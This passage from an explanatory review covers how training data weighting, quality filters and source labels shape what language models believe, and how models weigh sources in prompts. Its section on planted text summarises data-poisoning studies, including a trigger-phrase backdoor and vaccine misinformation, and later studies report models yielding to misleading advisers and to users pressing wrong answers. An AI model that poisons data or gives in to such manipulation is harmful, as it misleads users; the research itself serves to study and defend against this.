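The model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but saw less than half of the filtered web pages even once, so a Wikipedia article counted for about as much as eight web pages of the same length. OpenAI accepted that the model would memorise the favoured collections a little too closely in exchange for better text. It favoured only one of the two book collections, and the model saw the other about as rarely as the web pages. WebText2 came from links on Reddit that had received at least a few upvotes, so Reddit users had a small influence on which pages were included.

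These weights can determine which of two claims a model learns. In Krestnikov's experiments, when a single falsehood competed with the truth, the model favoured whichever was more frequent. Suppose Wikipedia gives a chemist's correct birthday and five web pages copy a wrong one. The wrong date is five times as common in the collected text, but with GPT-3's weights the right date would appear in training 3.4 times on average and the wrong one 2.2 times. If Wikipedia had the wrong date instead, it would outweigh up to seven web pages that had the right one.

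Developers still set such weights by hand. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of openly licensed text, from which its creators trained a model called Comma. To estimate the quality of each source, they trained a small model on that source alone and scored it on a set of test tasks. A source's size was a poor guide to its quality. In the final mix, they repeated scientific papers six times, used court opinions once, and included only a quarter of the Biodiversity Heritage Library. The small models' scores are evidence of how useful a source is for doing tasks, which is related to, but different from, whether its statements are true.

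### What quality filters reward

The basic filters mostly remove junk. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the steps behind FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Its developers blocked adult sites, kept pages that a classifier recognised as English, and removed repetitive text and near-duplicates. A well-formed English page from the conspiracy site could pass all of these steps.

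FineWeb-Edu is a more strictly filtered subset of FineWeb. Its developers had a version of Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate those scores (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They ran the classifier over all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the total.

Llama scored the pages by adding up points, following instructions that *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses almost unchanged. A page earns its third point by introducing "key concepts relevant to school curricula", and its fourth by being highly relevant to teaching at or below grade-school level and having "a clear and consistent writing style". The instructions give no points for accuracy and do not mention who wrote the page, so a clear but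 obsolete textbook chapter could score well while a correct but clumsily written drug warning fails.

Other filters measure quality by similarity to chosen examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method. A developer picks a small set of good texts, trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, and keeps the pages that the classifier ranks highest. For *MiniCPM4* (2025), the good texts included sets of instructions and answers, a collection of plain-language explanations called ELI5, teaching materials, textbook-style passages written by language models, and selected web pages.

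*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* also found that filtering improved models' benchmark scores without necessarily making them better at predicting the good texts that had served as the standard. The paper suggests that the classifier favours the good texts least like the ordinary web, so in effect it filters the standard too. This makes it harder to say that a high score from the classifier measures quality in general.

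Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether the scores respond to style. They instructed a large language model to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information, then scored both versions with three classifiers. The average FineWeb-Edu classifier score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two averages rose by slightly more. Depending on the classifier, rewriting moved about 5–7% of pages from a score of 2 or less to the usual threshold of 3 or above. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

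A score that measured truth would have stayed the same. It is less clear that the classifiers misjudged educational value, because a reorganised page may be easier to learn from. The rewriting model may also have changed some of the content by accident. But in a further test, three people rated each of 100 pages using the same instructions as Llama, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on typical pages. It still suggests that part of the problem lies in the Llama ratings used to train the classifier.

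Some developers do ask about accuracy. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, compares four classifiers, one of which was trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar, depth and general usefulness. An accuracy rating is useful to the extent that the rating model's training data covered the subject. The model might mark down a page that says vaccines cause autism, because its training data included a great deal about that claim. It can't check a new warning about a drug, so it would have to rate that page by how it reads.

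Information about what is true can also enter a corpus through the choice of filter. Developers compare filters by training models on the filtered text and testing them on questions whose answers people have already settled. On question sets such as MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better than those trained on the other open web datasets. Choosing a filter by such results provides a weak outside check on truth, which a pure text predictor lacks, but only for the kinds of questions found in exams.

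Even this evidence has a rival explanation, because a model trained on a filtered corpus could score better partly by having practised the test format or seen the answers. *Gaperon* suggests that educational filters may favour pages that look like exams, and possibly pages that contain the test questions themselves. It describes hiding 35 benchmark items in a large collection of web documents and measuring how highly each of the four classifiers ranked them. It concludes that the way developers train a classifier can strongly affect how much test material gets into a corpus.

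### Whether filtering is a form of vigilance

People who filter a corpus do some of the same checking as a vigilant hearer. When OpenAI's developers sampled Wikipedia more often than the open web, they relied on its reputation, much as the reader of the drug notice relied on the health agency's. Judging a page by its style is harder to defend, but adults do that too, and sloppy pages are probably wrong more often.

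A vigilant hearer considers whether a speaker is competent and honest about a particular subject, whereas a filter gives one score to a page or one weight to a whole source, and nobody considers what the writer stood to gain. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also point out that pretraining needs too much text for anyone to check by hand.

Rejecting a source also affects people and models differently. An adult who dismisses the conspiracy site's warning remembers, at least for a while, that the site is unreliable. A model whose developers removed the site from its training data learns nothing about it, and so has less experience to help it recognise a page in the same style that a user later pastes in. In Ravfogel's toy world, a model trained only on accurate texts never developed an internal distinction between true and false statements. Complete filtering might therefore produce a model that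 repeats fewer falsehoods on its own but is worse at handling those in its input. This worry is theoretical for now, because no developer filters that strictly.

### Putting the source before the text

A developer can mark where each text came from instead of removing poor text. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) tested this idea on invented biographies, which gave details such as a person's birth date, university and employer. It measured how many bits of this knowledge a model could store per parameter. A model trained only on these biographies, seeing each fact 100 times, stored about one bit per parameter.

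They then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million. The pool was so large that each person appeared less than once on average, and the model could learn almost nothing about them. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model's capacity for these facts fell by as much as a factor of 20. For a model with 100 million parameters, that would mean storing about 5 million bits of useful knowledge instead of 100 million.

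Allen-Zhu and Li then put one special token at the start of every useful biography. The loss in capacity shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and it disappeared when each fact appeared 300 times in training. Presumably the junk had done damage because both kinds of biography looked alike, so many of the model's updates went toward storing people who would never appear again. The token distinguished the two kinds. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that nobody told the model what the token meant. They compare it to putting Wikipedia's domain name before every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest that developers label all pretraining text this way.

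The result resembles the one with random tags in two-stage fine-tuning, but here the facts in the junk were too rare to learn, not false. When Allen-Zhu and Li used junk about only 1,000 people, which repeated the same facts many times, it did no harm even without a token. The model was therefore learning which text contained facts that would come up again. If the useful biographies had been a hundred versions of one conspiracy theory, the token would presumably have helped the model learn that theory.

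Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's domain name before each document. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model was not trained to predict the domain name. The last 10%, called the cooldown, used plain text because users' questions normally arrive without a domain name. Without the cooldown, the model did worse than one trained ordinarily, averaging 50.3% rather than 55.7% on ten benchmarks when the tests omitted domain names.

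With the cooldown, a model of 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. The gain in accuracy is only one percentage point, which matters much more for the cost of training than for the quality of the model's answers. The researchers also saw gains at other model sizes and on other web corpora, though they ran each experiment only once.

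To find out why the labels helped, they replaced the domain name with other things.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Domain name | 56.7% |
| Full web address | 56.8% |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2% |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7% |
| A topic of two or three words, written by a model | 56.6% |

A random string worked as well as the site's real name as a label. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents, and that their meaning is unnecessary. The models could still be learning something like whom to trust, because a model could work out from the text that follows a string whether the string belongs to a good source, as Krasheninnikov's did with random tags. The result for topics is stronger evidence against this. A label such as "gaming forum" covers both reliable and unreliable writers, and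 it helped almost as much as the site's name.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, as Allen-Zhu and Li thought, or may use the labels to organise what it learns without identifying which group is better. Their experiments don't distinguish between these hypotheses.

The labels clearly strengthened source modelling. Even after the cooldown, the researchers could change a model's answers by putting an address before the question. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic. These results are not evidence that the model had learned Fact Monster's claims more firmly than 4chan's.

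Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a larger saving. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and put the full web address before 90% of the documents, with the unlabelled ones mixed in throughout. After 60 billion tokens, the labelled model matched what an ordinary one reached after 100 billion. At the end of training, the labelled model scored 47.8% and the ordinary one 46.7%, so this gain, too, was about one point. It appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples; without them, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of the cooldown method, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

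In that study, labelling pages with their quality scores had no effect. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that finer scores helped. Labels of 3, 4 or 5 made no difference, but scores from about 25 to 50 cut the data needed by 40%, as much as web addresses did. Combining a fine score with an address brought no further gain.

A person deciding whom to believe would find even a three-step rating useful. The models needed dozens of steps, which fits better with the idea that labels sort text into many small groups. The test isn't decisive, though, because FineWeb-Edu had already excluded everything below 3, leaving little poor text to warn about. Fan and colleagues also tested the domain name alone, which raised the average from 46.7% to 47.2%, compared with 47.7% for the whole web address. Much of the remaining gain probably came from the end of the address,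 which often summarises the page.

In another run, they replaced the labels with the same five new, meaningless tokens for every document. This also helped slightly, raising the average to 47.1%. Afterwards, the model's attention to those tokens, meaning how much it drew on them while processing a text, differed between documents of high and low quality. Models can evidently sort text by quality without labels. The experiment didn't address whether they then learn more from the better group.

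Labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. They trained some models with labels on half of the texts, which revealed some or all of the five choices, and trained others with no labels. They then gave every model the beginning of an unlabelled string and had it write the rest.

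| Symbols given | Correct strings, no labels | Correct strings, full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 82% |

When the beginning was short, the models with full labels could not infer the grammar from it. After five symbols, linear probes on those models' activations predicted the grammar no better than chance. A model that can often read the grammar off a label apparently gets less practice at inferring it from the text. The difference disappeared with longer beginnings, which is consistent with the finding that web addresses helped only when the prompt contained examples.

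If the same holds for real text, labels could make models worse at judging sources when the label is missing. Users often paste in a paragraph without its web address, and a model trained on labelled pages might be slower to recognize that it reads like the conspiracy site. Artificial grammars are very different from web pages, however, and a paragraph usually contains more clues than five symbols do.

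Labels are now part of full-scale training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose developers began each training text with labels for its content type, language, subject and source. At first the model also had to predict these labels, and later only the text after them. The paper gives efficiency and faster learning as the reasons. None of the methods in this section rewards truth itself. A label helps the model when it makes the rest of the page easier to predict, and the name of either Wikipedia or a propaganda site can do that.

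### False text that somebody has planted

Filters screen for text that is badly written, repetitive or unlike a textbook, and a careful liar can avoid all three. Several research groups have measured how little planted text it takes to change a model.

The study closest to the drug warning example is Alber and colleagues' *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with generated articles containing false claims about vaccines. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model produced 4.8% more harmful medical content than a clean one. The effect is modest, but the altered models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed it.

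Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether later training removes such effects. They planted several kinds of text in the pretraining data, including some meant to make a model favour a particular product or assert a particular falsehood. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the data, three of the four kinds of attack, including belief manipulation, still had a measurable effect after the models were trained as chat assistants.

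The percentage of planted text in a corpus may be a misleading measure of how hard it is to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. But no other text used the phrase, so nothing in the corpus counteracted the planted documents. If 250 documents made a false claim about Paris, they would probably have little effect among millions of other pages about the city, whereas a false claim about an obscure drug or a minor official in a small country might not be contradicted anywhere in the corpus.

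It is harder to estimate how many planted pages would survive filtering. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that an attacker could rewrite pages to suit a quality classifier. In their test, over 90% of the pages that had failed still failed after rewriting. An attacker who wrote pages for the classifier from the start would presumably get a larger share through.

### The Pravda network

Many people believe that a campaign to plant text in training data is already under way. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels in dozens of languages. (It is unrelated to the newspaper in Hovland and Weiss's experiment.) The sites have few human readers and published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested in early 2025 that the sites might be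 intended for the software that collects text for language models, and called the practice LLM grooming.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025. It asked each chatbot about each of 15 false claims that the network had spread, once with a neutral question, once with a question that assumed the claim was true, and once with a request from somebody who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 answers and debunked it in 48%. In 56 answers they linked directly to the network's articles.

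In *LLM grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation that chatbots refer to the Pravda network because someone manipulated their training. They asked four chatbots about Russian disinformation and found that about 5% of the answers repeated it and about 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references came mainly in reply to narrow questions on which reputable outlets had published little. Such a subject is called a data void, meaning it has so little reliable coverage that whoever writes about it dominates the results. On this view, the chatbots found the network's articles because there was hardly anything else to find, which could happen without any manipulation of their training.

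The 33% and 5% figures conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard started from claims that the network was known to push, and two-thirds of its prompts either assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. This fairly tests how a chatbot responds under pressure, but the result overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter the falsehood.

The links matter more for the question of training. A chatbot that links to a current article has most likely just searched the web and read the article in its prompt. Its answer shows how the system treats sources it retrieves, but not whether the network's text changed the model's parameters. Grooming in the strict sense would have to show up with web search switched off, and the headline figures from these audits don't separate the effects of retrieval from those of training.

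Publishers' decisions make the voids larger. A website can use a robots.txt file to tell automated crawlers to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, while misinformation sites named fewer than one. Crawlers can ignore the file, and developers can pay publishers for their text, so the difference in what models are trained on may be smaller. But if crawlers obey the file, the next corpus will include the false report without the newspaper's correction.

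Missing coverage explains the answers in these audits more convincingly than grooming does. That is not especially reassuring, because anyone who wanted to plant a claim would choose a subject nobody else had written about.

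## How finished models weigh sources named in the prompt

When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds go into its prompt, usually with the publishers' names attached. Those names can affect its answer even though its training is over. A vigilant listener considers what kind of source she is hearing from and how often it has been right, examines its evidence, acts on warnings about it, and asks what it stands to gain. Researchers have tested models on each of these habits separately.

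### What kind of source it is

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. The people, buildings and events in the tables were fictional, so the models could not already know the answers. Above each table, the researchers named an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user as the source. They compared the probabilities each model gave the two answers with and without the sources. If the probability of the government's answer rose from 50% to 60% when the sources were added, the model had a 10-point preference for the government over the other source. The models saw each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders, because they also tend to favour an answer for its position.

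Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Overall, government ranked first, then newspapers, then private people and social media users. All the models favoured a table with a source over one without, and a high-circulation newspaper over a low-circulation one. Academic titles made little difference.

This order resembles the preference for newspaper-style text that Li and colleagues found in training, and it is a sensible starting point when the question is a stranger's date of birth. But it ranks only types of source, while a vigilant listener also considers the subject. A civil registry, for example, is a good source on birthdays but a poor one on its own mistakes. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that Hovland and Weiss's readers found one physicist more credible than a newspaper.

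The ranking was also easy to overturn. The researchers set one government table against social media users in three ways.

| What opposed the government's table | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points |
| One user, whose table appeared twice | 30.0 points |

When the prompt contained two copies of the rival table, every model switched to the social media answer, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users agreed but their table appeared only once, the models kept the government's answer. A listener should do the opposite, because only a second user's agreement adds evidence. People also find repeated statements more believable, but the effect on models matters more in practice, because a search that returns five of the Pravda network's copies puts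 the same claim in the prompt five times.

Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, though usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a small version of Google's Gemma to answer as it would have without the repeated table. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government source.

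How credible a model rates a source can also differ from how much that source influences its answers. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Asking a chatbot which news sites are credible may therefore reveal little about which ones influence its answers.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), the paper behind the Learn2Discern benchmark, distinguishes two possible failures. A model may misjudge a source's reliability, or it may judge the source correctly but ignore that judgement when it revises its answer. The benchmark attributes altered answers to real news sites whose reliability outsiders have rated. To measure the first failure, the researchers had models rate each source before answering. The models' ratings had a correlation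 of 0.41 with the outside ratings, so they were somewhat informative but often wrong.

Larger and newer models were generally better at telling true claims from false ones and at defending answers that were already correct, but they were no better at adjusting to a source's reliability. Scale apparently improves a model's ability to check a claim against what it already knows, which doesn't help when it knows nothing about the claim. The prompts were hearsay, since a user reported what a site had published and might have misreported it, but the researchers got similar results with another framing.

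### What it has got right before

A reader can judge an unfamiliar source by its record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a twenty-week log from an invented village where two men forecast the river's level. One was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated how likely various claims were to be true, from 0 to 100. Each claim appeared in separate prompts, endorsed by the better forecaster, the worse one, or nobody. The table gives the difference in points between the two forecasters' endorsements.

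| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models used the record to judge new forecasts. A Bayesian listener who took the record at face value and thought both outcomes equally likely would give the better forecaster's prediction a probability of 0.9 and the other's 0.5, a difference of 40 percentage points. Qwen and Sonnet came close to that difference. GPT-5 and Llama showed less than half of it, although they chose the better forecaster almost every time when asked whom to consult.

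The last two columns concern explanations of village events. A recurring fever, for example, was attributed either to conditions in the goat pens or to spirits of the burial ground. Five models gave the better forecaster much more weight on natural causes and almost none on spiritual ones. It is hard to say how much weight he deserved. A man who forecasts a river well may be careful in general, but he hasn't shown that he knows anything about fevers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek relied on his record as much for fevers as for the river, which looks too generous. At the other extreme, Llama did not use his record even for other facts about the same river, such as whether the ford used to be deeper. The task never revealed the true causes, so it can't show which model was right.

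The figures for spiritual causes could also be low because the models' ratings started low. Without any endorsement, the models rated those claims between 0 and 7, which left little room for a bad forecaster's endorsement to lower the ratings. Guan therefore had the models answer as residents of a village where spirits exist, and the starting ratings rose to between 26 and 63. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still moved only 5 to 9 points on spiritual causes, compared with about 25 on natural ones. Qwen now moved 18 points on spiritual causes and 15 on natural ones, so its earlier gap probably came from the low starting point.

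The models also responded to how the forecaster explained his success. In some prompts he read a marked post in the water, and in others he heard from a river spirit. He made the same 18 correct forecasts in both cases, but he had 5 to 18 points less influence on natural claims when he credited the spirit. People would probably discount him too, because that explanation makes his record look more like luck. For Haiku and Qwen, crediting an intuitive feeling for the river reduced his influence about as much, so these two models may have been responding to the lack of a method that anyone could check.

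Guan also compared the models with people. Hoogeveen and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, deliberately meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. One statement called the cosmos "an interface between faith and empathy". On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's statements 4.34 for credibility and the guru's 3.69. Guan had the six models rate the same statements, both as themselves and as one of 301 of the original participants. The guru's statements scored higher in ten of the twelve pairings of model and role, and the two sources tied in the other two.

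Guan then wrote two equally empty statements in the vocabulary of physics. The guru's rating fell in all twelve cases, and the scientist was rated higher than the guru in ten. The models seem to have rated how well the words suited the speaker. Predicting text teaches this, because gurus talk about faith and the cosmos more often than physicists do. People also know how gurus talk, but they gave the scientist credit even for statements that sounded like a guru's. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it can show that the reversal happens but not how general it is.

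### Whether its evidence is any good

A source with a good reputation can still have bad evidence. In the group thread used in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, three sources might put a company's customer retention at around 82% while an analyst puts it much lower. The researchers varied only the analyst's message. They measured his influence with psychologists' formula for the weight of advice, but used the other sources' average in place of the listener's first guess. A score of 0 means the model's estimate matched the others' average, and 1 means it matched the analyst's estimate.

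The analyst gained influence when he described a sensible method and gave valid statistics. When he described the same method but gave impossible statistics, the numbers added about 74% as much influence. In one case he reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. A sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide, nearly sixty times as wide as his. When asked which source they would rely on most, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time and the analyst with a bare claim 7–36% of the time.

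When asked to review the analyst's claim on its own, the models identified the narrow interval at least 95% of the time. In the thread, their written reasoning questioned it in 12–29% of cases, and in those cases they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time. Linear probes trained on two models' activations could tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the claim stood alone, but did no better than chance when it appeared among four sources.

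In the marketing version of the test, the flaw was a p-value too small for the design of the study. The models identified it only 0% to 23% of the time even in isolation, so this version doesn't show that they failed to use a check they could perform. GPT-5.4 also caught the flaw in the public health version only 20% of the time.

The researchers tried a prompt that named the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that it caused blanket scepticism, because the models that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. Their figures are a little more encouraging, because Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 distinguished the two much better with the checklist than without it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the analyst's influence fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when his statistics were impossible and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 0.48 to 0.26 and from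 0.58 to 0.54 respectively. The checklist is not a practical remedy, since whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance what is wrong with the evidence.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found the same gap between checking an answer and using it in much larger experiments, with twelve models and over ten million trials. They tested separately whether a model could answer a question, whether it could judge a proposed answer, and whether it would adopt that answer when a tool or user supplied it. In logic problems, models adopted proposed answers that they had correctly rejected 93–100% of the time.

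Their theory describes how an outside answer changes a model's own opinion. If q(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y beforehand, then afterwards

p(y) ∝ q(y)ʷ · exp φ(y),

where φ is a boost that goes only to the proposed answer, and w is the weight that the model puts on its own earlier opinion. Bayes' rule requires w to be 1. In nine models doing arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model thinks the right sum nine times as likely as a particular wrong one. With w at 0.4, the odds shrink to 2.4 to 1 before the outside answer gets any boost at all, so a faulty calculator needs to contribute little to win. Yaniv's students did the reverse, putting too much weight on their own first guesses.

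The formula also explains why some wrong answers are more dangerous than others. An answer the model already leans toward starts with a higher q, so it needs less support from the source. A calculator that makes the same mistakes a model tends to make will therefore mislead that model more than one that makes random mistakes equally often.

### When the prompt calls it unreliable

The easiest way to help a model judge a source would be to state how reliable the source is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested this with four-option multiple-choice questions. They first added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)", choosing the hinted option regardless of whether it was correct. In other prompts, they replaced the professor with the user's friend or dog. They had three small models answer each question hundreds of times to estimate the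 probability of each answer.

The researchers measured how much each hint changed the log-odds of the hinted option. The log-odds are the logarithm of that option's probability divided by the combined probability of the other options. The professor's hint moved the models most, while the friend's and the dog's had nearly the same effect. The dog's hint raised the log-odds by at least 2 in the two models they studied further, versions of Qwen and Gemma. A rise of 2 takes an option from 25% to 71%.

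A dog's opinion is not evidence, but a person who reports one may be hinting at her own. The next test removed that excuse. The researchers told the models how often a predictor was right, from 0% to 100% of the time, and that it otherwise chose one of the three wrong options at random. Call its accuracy r. If the hinted option is correct, the predictor names it with probability r, and if another option is correct, it names it with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the hinted option should change by

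log(3r / (1 − r)).

The change is zero at 25% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing, and negative below that. At 0%, the hint rules the option out.

Both models moved toward the hinted option at every stated accuracy, including 25% and 0%. When the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the shift grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, far less than the 5.89 that Bayes' rule requires. Both models did move away from an option when a professor thought that the answer was *not* that option, but they failed to infer from the predictor's record that they should. Four-year-olds made a similar inference about the "big liar" in Mascaro and Sperber's experiment.

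Even a hint attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" had a small effect, raising the log-odds of the suggested option by about 0.44 on average, enough to take an option from 25% to 34%. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes treated the suggestion as an instruction and sometimes rejected it because of the stated intent. When the researchers put a hint inside a mock web passage and warned the models not to trust it, the warning reduced the shift by one or two units of log-odds but left it well above zero.

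Guo and colleagues suggest that training by reward may cause this. If raters reward a model whenever it goes along with a hint, it will learn to go along with hints from any source. They could not test this directly because they had no checkpoints from before the reward training, so they built a small transformer and gave it hints from an informative and an uninformative source. After they rewarded it equally for following either, it followed the uninformative one too. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the real models may have come to follow such hints in another way.

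The main reason for caution is that the models were small, with two to four billion parameters, and the test of stated accuracy covered only two of them. Testing larger models this way would take a lot of computation because each question needs hundreds of answers. The study also had no human comparison, and people may not completely ignore a worthless hint either.

### What it stands to gain

Adults judge honesty much better from a speaker's motives than from his manner. Wu and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models adjust for an adviser's incentives. Robinson and colleagues summarise the models' adjustment as close to optimal in controlled settings and weaker in realistic ones, such as online advertising text. That is plausible, since experimenters usually state the incentive, while people reading an advertisement have to notice it themselves.

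Robinson and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the adviser's aim is hidden. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download on a set of websites, pick the best of several online listings, or choose which change to accept into a program. The first two tasks used material from real malware sites and scams. At each step, the models received advice from GPT-5, which had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead.

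Without advice, the models solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this by about 20 points, and misleading advice lowered it by about 41. A model's ability without advice did not predict how well it would resist misleading advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the websites and 10 on the programming tasks. There were only 24 tasks, four of them on the websites, so the figures for single models are rough.

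The models could recognise bad advice when the researchers asked about it. On a scale from −1 for an action that would defeat the task to 1 for an ideal one, they rated misleading advice at −0.47 on average and helpful advice at 0.54. As with the fabricated statistics, the judgement was available and the models did not act on it. Robinson and colleagues therefore built a system around the model that forces the judgement into the decision. One query works out what the adviser wants done, a second rates that action without seeing the adviser's argument, and a third picks an action as if there had been no advice. The system then updates its trust in the adviser, λ, from the rating v:

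λ_new = λ + 0.5 · |v| · (P − λ), where P = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)].

P is the Bayesian estimate of the probability that the adviser means well. When the adviser's choice differs from the model's, the system follows the adviser only if λ is higher than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds on its own.

This recovered about 36 of the 41 points lost to misleading advice. A sentence warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18. But both remedies also made the models do worse with a helpful adviser, by 17 and 16 points respectively. The formula shows why. If λ starts at 0.5, a single piece of advice with a positive rating raises it to 0.5 + v²/4. With τ at 0.7, the system will follow the adviser only if v is above 0.89, but the average rating of helpful advice was 0.54. When each task consists of one decision, a good adviser has little chance to gain the system's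 trust.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured the same trade-off in seven models by simulating a user who disagreed with them. For each model, they collected questions that it consistently got right and questions that it consistently got wrong. The user then pressed for a wrong answer to the former and the right answer to the latter, with identical wording. A vigilant model would change its answer only on the questions it had got wrong.

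To separate good judgement from mere stubbornness, they used a measure from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of cases where the model gives way to a user who is right, and F the share where it gives way to one who is wrong. The model's ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into the matching point on a bell curve. If a model gives way to 80% of users who are right and 20% who are wrong, d′ is 1.68. If it gives way to 95% and 80%, it corrects more of its mistakes, but d′ is only 0.80. (On the same scale, Bond and DePaulo's judges score about 0.2 at telling truths from lies, though a model in this test can also rework the question.)

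Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three of Mistral's Ministral models scored below 0.9. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave in at least 96% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. Size alone did not explain the ranking, because the Llama model gave in to wrong users more often than a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters.

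The user could also claim to be an expert, repeat the demand, or name a textbook without describing its contents. The models could not look the book up. Compared with plain disagreement, naming a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give way. It also made four models worse at telling right users from wrong ones, even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, which gave an advantage to any model that recognised real titles. More forceful wording added little and made the GPT-6 models slightly less likely to give way.

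Basta and colleagues also told three models to change an answer only if the reason survived a second look. Under a claim of authority, Llama gave in to a wrong user in 11% of conversations, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna became more stubborn and no better at judging. As with the statistical checklist, the result means that when a model gives in less often, this is weak evidence of vigilance.

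### Which stage of training is responsible

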